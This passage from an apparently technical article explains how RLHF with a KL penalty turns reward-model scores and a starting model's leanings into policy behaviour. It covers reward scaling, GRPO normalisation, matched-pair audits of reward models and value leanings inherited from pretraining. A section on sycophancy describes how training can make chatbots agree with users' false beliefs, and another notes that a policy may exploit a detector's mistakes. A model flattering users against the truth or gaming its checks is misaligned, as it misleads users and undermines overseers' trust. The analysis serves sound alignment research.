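Ungrammatical strings are even harder to produce through training, because each improbable token lowers the string's starting probability. If a starting model gives each of the 20 tokens in a jumble a probability of one in ten thousand, the whole jumble has a log-probability of −184. With a β of 0.1, the jumble must score about 18 points higher than an ordinary, likely answer to become as probable after training. The highest-scoring string that Christian and colleagues found for "What is the best thing ever?" scored 9.7. A jumble with that score and that starting probability would become only as probable as an ordinary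 answer that scored about −8.7.

Such strings are still worth considering. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 0.01, the rare word needs an advantage of just 0.16 points, and the jumble needs 1.8. But training can only reinforce answers that it samples, so a real policy may never reach either.

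### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Whether 0.16 points is a large advantage depends on the reward model. Christian and colleagues published the mean and variance of each model's scores over the tokens that the models' vocabularies share. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column is the factor by which ideal training with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of one answer over another that scored one standard deviation lower.

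| Reward model | Mean score | Variance | Odds factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | below 0.001 | below 1.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.034 | 6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.193 | 81 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.28 | 1.957 | 1.2 million |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 9.558 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 11.991 | 10¹⁵ |

Differences in reward models' mean scores do not affect the optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward leaves that policy unchanged. For example, a mean of −30 rather than 17 does not by itself make a reward model penalize the policy more.

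The differences in spread matter because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The standard deviation of the Skywork model's scores is more than a hundred times that of ArmoRM's, so a β at which ArmoRM barely affects the policy would let the Skywork model override almost any leaning in the starting model. Even two versions of the Skywork model with the same base model and size have score variances of 12.0 and 1.0. An auditor can therefore tell little from a one-point gap in raw scores without knowing the reward model's scale and the β that the developer used with it.

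In principle, the Bradley–Terry loss should fix the scale, because a one-point gap is supposed to mean that 73 percent of labelers prefer the higher-scoring answer. But not every developer trains with that loss alone. ArmoRM, for example, combines scores for several objectives. A reward model can also overfit its comparisons and exaggerate the gaps. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can then correct for the reward model's overconfidence.

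Developers often deal with scale by normalising the rewards, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The penalty for each nat of distance is then β standard deviations of reward, whichever reward model they use. The published variances would be a poor basis for this, since most tokens are absurd answers and a chatbot's real answers may differ much less in score. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines several reward signals, samples answers from the supervised fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins and uses the mean and standard deviation of their rewards throughout training. Statistics updated during training would drift as the policy changed.

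Dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes different reward models more comparable, but it also gives the starting model another way to affect the result. In the example with the one-point gap, suppose the developer calculates the standard deviation from that one prompt. If the starting model outputs "freedom" half the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the normalised gap is 2. If it outputs "freedom" 10 percent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the gap is 3.3. With a β of 1, the second model would end up outputting "freedom" 76 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without normalisation. Developers usually pool many prompts, which weakens this effect.

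Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, normalises rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers from the current policy, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for large groups, the effective penalty weight is β times the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. As the policy settles on one answer, that standard deviation shrinks, so the penalty weakens.

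GRPO's penalty also behaves like a KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference policy's answers. The optimum is therefore no longer the reference probability times exp(r/β). If there are only two possible answers and the groups are large, the final probability of the better-scoring one is

π = ( 2β²p + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p(1−p)) ) / ( 2(1 + β²) )

where p is its probability under the reference policy. The size of the reward gap does not appear in the formula. With a β of 1, a starting model that says "freedom" 10 percent of the time ends at 59 percent, whether "freedom" scores a hundredth of a point above "love" or ten points above it. With a β of 0.04, which was then the default in Hugging Face's training library, the policy says "freedom" more than 99.8 percent of the time from any starting share above zero.

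In this two-answer case, an auditor needs only the sign of the gap, and the starting model hardly matters at such a small β. This is the most favourable case for predicting a policy's answers from a reward model's ranking. The result is theoretical and concerns policies that further training would not change. Vojnovic and Yun note that the reward term of ordinary RLHF returns if developers subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

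### A perfect reward model and a skewed start

The argument so far holds even if the reward model is right. Suppose its one-point gap correctly reflects that 73 percent of people prefer "freedom" to "love". If the starting model produces "freedom" 10 percent of the time and β is 1, the trained policy produces it only 23 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, because it comes from the training objective and would remain even with a flawless reward model.

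Their standard of comparison is a preference-matching policy, which gives each answer a probability of exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. With two answers, such a policy would say "freedom" 73 percent of the time. Write p_ref for the starting share of an answer, and p_reward for σ(gap/β), the share that training would produce from an even start. The trained policy's share is then

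p_ref·p_reward / ( p_ref·p_reward + (1 − p_ref)·(1 − p_reward) )

In general, this equals the labelers' 73 percent only if the starting model is evenly split and β is 1. An uneven starting model pulls the policy towards the option that model already produces more often, and a β below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference.

The second distortion can be very large. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share p of people prefer an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by p^(1/β). With a β of 0.1, p is raised to the tenth power, so if two answers start out equally likely, the one that 80 percent of people prefer ends up with a probability of 99.9999 percent.

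Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The second explanation fits the formula better, because removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty combines a reward for varied answers with a pull towards the reference policy, and that β sets the strength of both. A developer who raises β to get more variety therefore also keeps more of the starting model's leanings. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts separate weights.

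In the extreme case, the starting model gives one of two answers essentially no probability, and the policy then does the same, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. (Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for what happens without any KL penalty.) To see how common such starting points are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each of many prompts and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. For both language models they tested, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

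This is weaker evidence of lost minority opinions than it may seem, because Xiao and colleagues did not measure the total probability of all the answers that express each opinion. Two paragraphs that express the same opinion could easily differ in probability by a factor of a billion. A long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses, and Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest length as a likely cause of their result.

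Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. The f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence, average some convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference policy's answers. For any of them, the optimum is still the reference probability multiplied by a function of the reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that most alternatives miss the labelers' proportions even when the starting model is uniform and β is 1, because that function is an exponential only with the KL divergence.

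They therefore looked for a different regulariser, the term that training adds to the reward. They required the optimal policy to match preferences for every possible set of rewards, which gave them a differential equation for the regulariser R as a function of an answer's probability π:

π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the solution is R = −log π. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Training then maximises the average of r − log π, which no longer includes the reference policy. The resulting policy is the same as one trained with a KL penalty, a β of 1 and a uniform starting model. Elle's method for auditing reward models assumes this policy.

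In practice, the starting model was hard to do without. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and the reward model had not learned to reject them all. With the new regulariser, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, and values that high indicate gibberish. Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the starting model exceeded a threshold, and kept the usual penalty for the rest, so their working method still relies on the starting model to identify natural language.

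For a study published in May 2024, researchers trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO on a public dataset of human preferences. They measured how far each policy's preference between two sampled answers diverged from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| | Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.16 |
| Divergence, preference matching | 1.57 | 0.68 |
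| Average answer length, standard RLHF | 108 tokens | 110 tokens |
| Average answer length, preference matching | 254 tokens | 229 tokens |

These are reductions of 29 and 41 percent, using the best threshold in each case. At the other values of β the team tried, the best reductions were between 13 and 26 percent. The remaining mismatch is still large. If a policy chose an answer 99.9 percent of the time and the reward model predicted that only one person in five would prefer it, the divergence would be 1.6.

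The side effects also make the improvement harder to interpret. Answers became more than twice as long and perplexity rose somewhat. Entropy fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, although the new term was meant to keep answers varied. By the paper's own measure, the standard Llama run with a β of 1 ended only 0.01 from its starting model, so most of its mismatch of 2.23 was probably there before training. This fits the claim that a starting model's skew carries over to the policy, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a reward model has moved a policy a long way.

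### Whether a policy should match people's preferences

Using the word "bias" assumes that a policy should give each answer in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. There is a good case for this when many people rely on the same chatbot. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other options. A chatbot that gave the majority's answer 99 percent of the time would hide the disagreement.

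But matching can also give fewer users the answer they prefer. Suppose again that 73 percent of users prefer "freedom" and 27 percent prefer "love". A chatbot that always says "freedom" gives 73 percent of them their preferred answer, while one that picks at random in the same proportions does so for only 61 percent. A longer answer that described both views might serve everyone better than either chatbot's answer, but neither the matching standard nor a one-word audit allows for it.

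Some disagreement is also error. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this is probably noise. Exaggerating the majority's preference can then cancel out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does. The method Slocum and colleagues proposed performed best at a setting between standard training and full proportionality, and quality declined as the policy got closer to full proportionality.

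Xiao and colleagues accept part of this objection. They ask for matching only on questions that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion, such as what the greatest thing ever is. But their divergence measure averages over all the test prompts without separating opinion from fact. Their printed samples include a question about why birds migrate south for the winter. On a question like that, a policy that reliably gave the correct answer would count as mismatched if the labelers had been divided.

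## Why a reward model can dislike a trait and still spread it

Most of the answers compared so far were single words, but a trait such as flattery or vagueness can appear in many different answers, good and poor. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, so if a policy's flattering answers are usually also its best ones, training can make flattery more common even though the reward model lowers their scores for it.

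### Matched-pair audits

A matched-pair audit tests a reward model for a trait by comparing the scores of two answers that differ in that trait and are otherwise as alike as possible. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the trait can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the comparison also measures the effect of typos.

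Auditors usually make such pairs by asking a language model to rewrite an answer, but the model tends to change more than it should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites each answer twice. One test used a trait that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. A review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, which wrongly suggested that an opening vowel lowers the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows no effect. The method is correct on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive with the trait's.

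In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this method to five traits: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each trait and tested four open reward models, including versions of GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was the standard.

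The reward models chose the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs, whereas people chose it in 34 percent. They chose the answer with more jargon in 48 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent for people. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time. Both the reward models and people nearly always preferred lists, and the reward models chose the sycophantic answer a little less often than people did. Across all five traits, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote on 39.4 percent of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the votes, since the published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs they settled.

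The team traced some of these preferences to the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, the labelers chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model can learn such an association as a shortcut and then apply it more strongly than the labelers did.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the result. They used between 500 and 1,000 of these new pairs for each trait. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but the effect varied a lot:

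| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The reward models hadn't favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did, so it makes sense that the extra training overcorrected and caused the small increases for those traits. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The team didn't train a policy on either the original or the repaired reward models, so we don't know how much vaguer or plainer a chatbot would have become.

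### What changes a trait's frequency

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum shows what such a prediction would need. Write s for 1/β, so that s is zero before training and grows as the penalty weakens. The optimal policy is

π_s(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(s·r(x,y)) / Z(s)

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to s. The derivative of log Z(s) is the policy's average reward, E_s[r], so

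d log π_s(y|x) / ds = r(x,y) − E_s[r]

An answer therefore becomes more likely only while its score is above the policy's current average. Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so that E_s[g] is the trait's frequency. Multiplying the last equation by g·π_s and summing over all answers gives

d E_s[g] / ds = E_s[g·r] − E_s[g]·E_s[r] = Cov_s(g, r)

The trait's frequency changes at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and reward among the policy's own answers to the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so the formulas below are conversions.) If a share p of the answers has the trait, the covariance is

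Cov_s(g, r) = p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose the reward model gives a points for a good answer and b points for the trait, where b may be negative. The difference between the two averages is then

b + a·(share of good answers among those with the trait − share of good answers among those without it)

A matched-pair audit holds quality fixed, so it measures only b. The second term depends on which answers the policy writes, and it can easily be larger than b and have the opposite sign.

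In another experiment, Reber and colleagues made helpfulness and complexity increasingly correlated in the test data. The simple comparison of averages showed a growing effect of helpfulness on the score, while the matched estimate stayed nearly constant. The matched estimate is right about what the reward model responds to. But a policy whose helpful answers are also its complex ones would change faster under training, and a comparison of averages would capture that if the auditor computed it on the policy's own answers, prompt by prompt.

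Training will likewise lengthen a policy's answers if its longer answers are also its better ones, even if the reward model doesn't favour length itself. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons, but they note that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a trait affects the behaviour of a language model aligned with it.

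### A penalised trait that spreads

Suppose a reference policy's answers to some prompt divide up as follows.

| | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 40% | 10% |
| Poor answers | 10% | 40% |

The reward model gives 2 points for a good answer and takes off 0.5 for the trait. In every matched pair, the answer with the trait loses by half a point. Ideal training then produces these policies:

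| | Good answers | Answers with the trait | Covariance of trait and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | +0.175 |
| β = 1 | 85% | 62% | +0.032 |
| β = 0.5 | 97% | 58% | −0.091 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.9% | 35% | −0.113 |

Before training, 80 percent of the answers with the trait are good, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Answers with the trait therefore score 1.1 on average, despite the penalty, while the others score 0.4, so the trait starts to spread. As poor answers disappear, the two groups become similar in quality, and the half-point penalty begins to determine which group scores higher. The trait's share peaks at about 62 percent when β is near 0.85 and falls back to 50 percent when β is about 0.36.

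At a β of 0.5, the covariance is negative, yet the trait is still more common than before training. The covariance at a given β shows only which way the frequency would move if the penalty were slightly weaker. The total change is the sum of the covariances as the penalty weakens to that β. An auditor who can sample from the policy can estimate these covariances without training anything.

Once nearly all answers are good, the odds that an answer has the trait are 4 to 1, the odds among the reference policy's good answers, multiplied by exp(−0.5/β), where 0.5 is the penalty for the trait. The trait ends up rarer than it was at the start only if the penalty is larger than β·log 4, or about 1.4β. With a β of 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 would nearly eliminate the trait, but a penalty of 0.05 would let it spread to 71 percent of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the answer with the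 trait wins, not by how many points, so their headline figures don't give the size of the penalty and can't be compared with β.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that reward models that disfavoured a trait in matched pairs still selected for it when it appeared in higher-quality responses.

Conversely, a badly biased reward model can have no effect on a policy. If the policy always or never flatters the user on some prompt, p(1 − p) is zero and no bonus for flattery can change how often it does so. A rare trait can still become common if the penalty is weak enough and the trait appears in the training samples.

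### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues use this mathematics to explain why chatbots often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their main theorem gives the total change in a trait's frequency using only the reference policy's answers:

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

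The trait becomes more common if answers that have it are over-represented among the high-scoring answers, with exp(r/β) setting how much the highest scores count. When β is large, this reduces to comparing average rewards, so sycophancy increases if the reference policy's agreeing answers score higher on average than its answers that correct the user. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of the size of its score.

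With a smaller β, average scores can wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce a trait, because a few very high scores may dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 99 percent score 0 and 1 percent score 5, so their average is only 0.05. With a β of 1, ideal training raises the rate of agreement slightly, from 50 to 52 percent. With a β of 0.5, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 3 percent. An auditor who sampled 50 answers might easily miss those corrections.

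The team also analyses how labelers' choices lead to such a reward. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labelers correctly, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 95 percent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make the policy less sycophantic.

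Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored these with three open reward models that had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The two sets weren't matched, because the correcting answers also had the advantage of being right. On those prompts, the reward models evidently gave too little weight to accuracy, or too much to something else.

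That something else may not be agreement, because the two instructions probably also produced different styles, with more encouragement in the agreeing answers, and the team didn't control for length or tone. By design, half the answers were agreeing and half were correcting, so the split doesn't show how often a real policy does either.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. The team used the reward model for best-of-n sampling on ordinary answers from a different language model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher in the first experiment and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. The sign of the reward gap on the artificial answers therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another model's ordinary answers, which is good evidence for the theory under best-of-n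 sampling.

There is much less evidence about training itself. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model, which is consistent with the theory. But this was an existing public model, and Shapira and colleagues didn't train it on the reward models whose gaps they had measured. Those gaps also might not predict an overall increase in sycophancy, because agreement scored lower on most prompts.

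### Correcting the reward for a particular policy

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its other answers. The penalty is

λ = max( 0, β·log(m₁/m₀) )

They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy. In the worked example, the reward model already takes off 0.5 for the trait. The formula adds a penalty of 0.49 when β is 1 and 0.16 when β is 0.5. It adds nothing when β is 0.25, because the existing penalty is enough. The right correction for a reward model therefore depends on the policy and on β.

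The penalty keeps training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the reference policy already had. It also requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and a policy under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, the team suggests a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which prevents an increase only on average. They didn't test the correction, but they cite a study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

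### Finding faults in the reward model

Matched pairs remain the right tool for finding what the reward model itself responds to. A reward model that adds points for padding is faulty no matter which policy a developer trains with it, and an auditor can find the fault before training starts.

Many audits test only traits that the auditors chose in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to compare two answers and suggest why a reward model scored one of them higher. They accepted a suggested behaviour only if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raised that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered that one's. These tests are needed because even the best version of their explainer produced suggestions that passed both less than half the time.

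This method found six suspected faults in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B from just 50 pairs of answers the model had scored. The faults included rewarding padding, polished wording and precise-looking confidence ranges that add no information. The team then built training pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Training on these pairs raised the reward model's score on a benchmark of such tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from extra data rather than from knowing the faults. The targeted pairs also lowered the model's score on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, from 63.5 to 62.2.

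Even fully repairing the reward model would leave the policy's own association between the trait and quality. Suppose the reward model in the worked example had added 0.5 points for the trait, and a developer removed that bonus. With a β of 0.25, the trait's share after ideal training would fall from 97 to 80 percent. It would still be above the 50 percent before training, because four out of five of the reference policy's good answers have the trait.

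## How the pretrained model enters both the reward and the policy

A reward model starts out as a language model and may keep some of what it learned in pretraining. If it does, a high score for "freedom" may come from the labelers, the pretraining text, or both, whereas the argument for auditing a reward model alone assumes that its scores record what people chose. A policy that starts from the same language model would then get any such leaning from pretraining twice, once in its starting probabilities and again in the scores.

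### Agency and communion in ten reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up to the exhaustive token search by mostly the same team, tested this on the same ten reward models. Four are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. The team used two categories from psychology, each with a dictionary of words that psychologists had already compiled and validated. Agency covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships with other people (love, family, friendship).

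Every reward model scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Of the prompts, 27 asked for the best thing ever, each in a different wording, and 27 asked for the worst. For each reward model and prompt, the team took the median rank of the agency words and that of the communion words.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The groups differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which the team describes as a medium effect. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the Llama-based models don't simply give agency words high scores whatever the question.

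A second dictionary, for five moral concerns, gave less clear results. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of prompt, and the Gemma-based models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. Differences that persist across both kinds of prompt look more like a tendency to score certain words higher regardless of the question than a judgement about what is good.

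The labels "agency" and "communion" are also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

Comparing ten public reward models can't establish that the base model causes the difference, because the models also differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. In the original token search, a shared base model explained about 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but most of that explanatory power disappeared when Christian and colleagues added the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard to the analysis. The case for inheritance therefore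 depends mainly on evidence from the language models themselves and from controlled training.

### The same split in the language models

The team looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, which had no instruction tuning, showed it too. The split existed before the reward models were trained, so their preference data can't have caused it.

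The team adapted the idea of an implicit reward to find the largest differences between two language models without choosing the words in advance. The implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama by training is β·log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Although Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, an auditor can still use this score to rank every token.

In practice, raw log-ratios bring junk to the top of the list. Suppose Llama gives a fragment of code a probability of 10⁻¹² and Gemma gives it 10⁻¹⁸. The log-ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. If "freedom" rises from 10 percent under Gemma to 50 percent under Llama, which any user would notice, the log-ratio is only 1.6. The team therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

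MWLR = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

The code fragment now scores about 7 × 10⁻¹², and "freedom" scores 0.48.

As a check, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and tested which measures could recover those words from the model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. The mixture-weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words at the top when the prompt format matched the one used in training. When the format didn't match, it tied for best with a measure that weights by the second model's probability alone. The team preferred the mixture version because swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

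The weighted scores are no longer a reward. If a developer trained Gemma on them, the optimal policy would not be Llama. The weighting also gives a large relative change in a rare answer a score near zero, even though a safety auditor might be looking for just such an answer. The measure is best read as a list of the differences that a user would see.

For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B was "Freedom", at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a piece of Markdown formatting scored lower. The team repeated the comparison for every pairing of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the bottom two of about 85,000 shared tokens. The gap generally grew with model size. The 21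 pairings reuse three Gemma models, so they are far from independent, but they show that the contrast isn't limited to two small models.

### Training reward models on identical data

The team then trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, with the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. It used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

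In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision". At the end of training, the Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one did.

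The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it was much smaller with about 100,000 or more. Because every run went through its data twice, runs with more pairs also had more training steps, so the effects of more data and longer training can't be separated. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's leanings, or erase them sooner.

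Reward models built from a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap from the others didn't narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, grew. It remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. More preference data evidently doesn't make all reward models converge at the same rate, if they converge at all.

The gap was also striking in GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their top words in the original token search were "love" and "freedom". Their developers used a method that keeps the base model's next-token layer and penalises the loss of its ability to generate text. The team suggests that this may have preserved the base model's leanings, so the best-known example of the contrast may be unusually strong.

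The base model's leanings probably survive partly because the preference data contain few comparisons that would change them. Few labelers ever compare "freedom" with "love" as one-word answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't directly train the reward model on comparisons missing from the data. The reward model has to generalise from other examples, and its base model shapes how it does so. If so, the base model's influence should be strongest on questions about values with one-word answers, and audits that rely on these questions will overstate how much it contributes to the scores of ordinary answers.

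*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* states that the bias produces meaningful differences in the behaviour of the finished language models. The paper infers this from the ten highest-scoring tokens and does not train a policy on any of these reward models. Whether a trained policy would favour those tokens depends on β and its starting model.

### The double effect

The formula for the optimum does show what to expect if a reward model inherits a leaning. Suppose its score is partly the log-probability that its base model, π_b, gives to the answer:

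r(x,y) = h(x,y) + α·log π_b(y|x)

Here α is the strength of the inherited part, in reward points per nat, and h is the rest of the reward, including whatever the labelers taught it. Putting this into the KL-regularised optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · π_b(y|x)^(α/β) · exp( h(x,y)/β )

If the reward model's base model is also the reference policy, the first two factors combine:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( h(x,y)/β )

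Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived this second formula in *Verbalized Sampling* to explain why chatbots' answers are so alike. When α is positive, the formula raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

If a starting model outputs "freedom" 60 percent of the time and "love" 40 percent, and h is the same for both, then setting α equal to β makes the exponent 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained policy outputs "freedom" 69 percent of the time and "love" 31 percent. Without the inherited term, the split would have stayed at 60/40. If α and β are both 0.1, the reward gap behind this change is only 0.04 points, which an auditor could easily dismiss.

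When the reward model and the policy have different base models, the two leanings multiply. In the table, the policy always starts at 60 percent "freedom" and h is always equal, but the reward model's base model varies.

| Reward model's base model says "freedom" | Policy after training, β = 2α | β = α | β = α/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 55% | 50% | 16% |
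| 20% | 43% | 27% | 0.1% |

In the third row, the leanings cancel exactly when β equals α. When β is smaller, the leaning of the reward model's base model outweighs the policy's, and a policy that initially favoured "freedom" ends up favouring "love", although no labeler expressed a preference between them. A developer who builds the reward model from another company's language model could bring that model's leanings into their own policy in this way.

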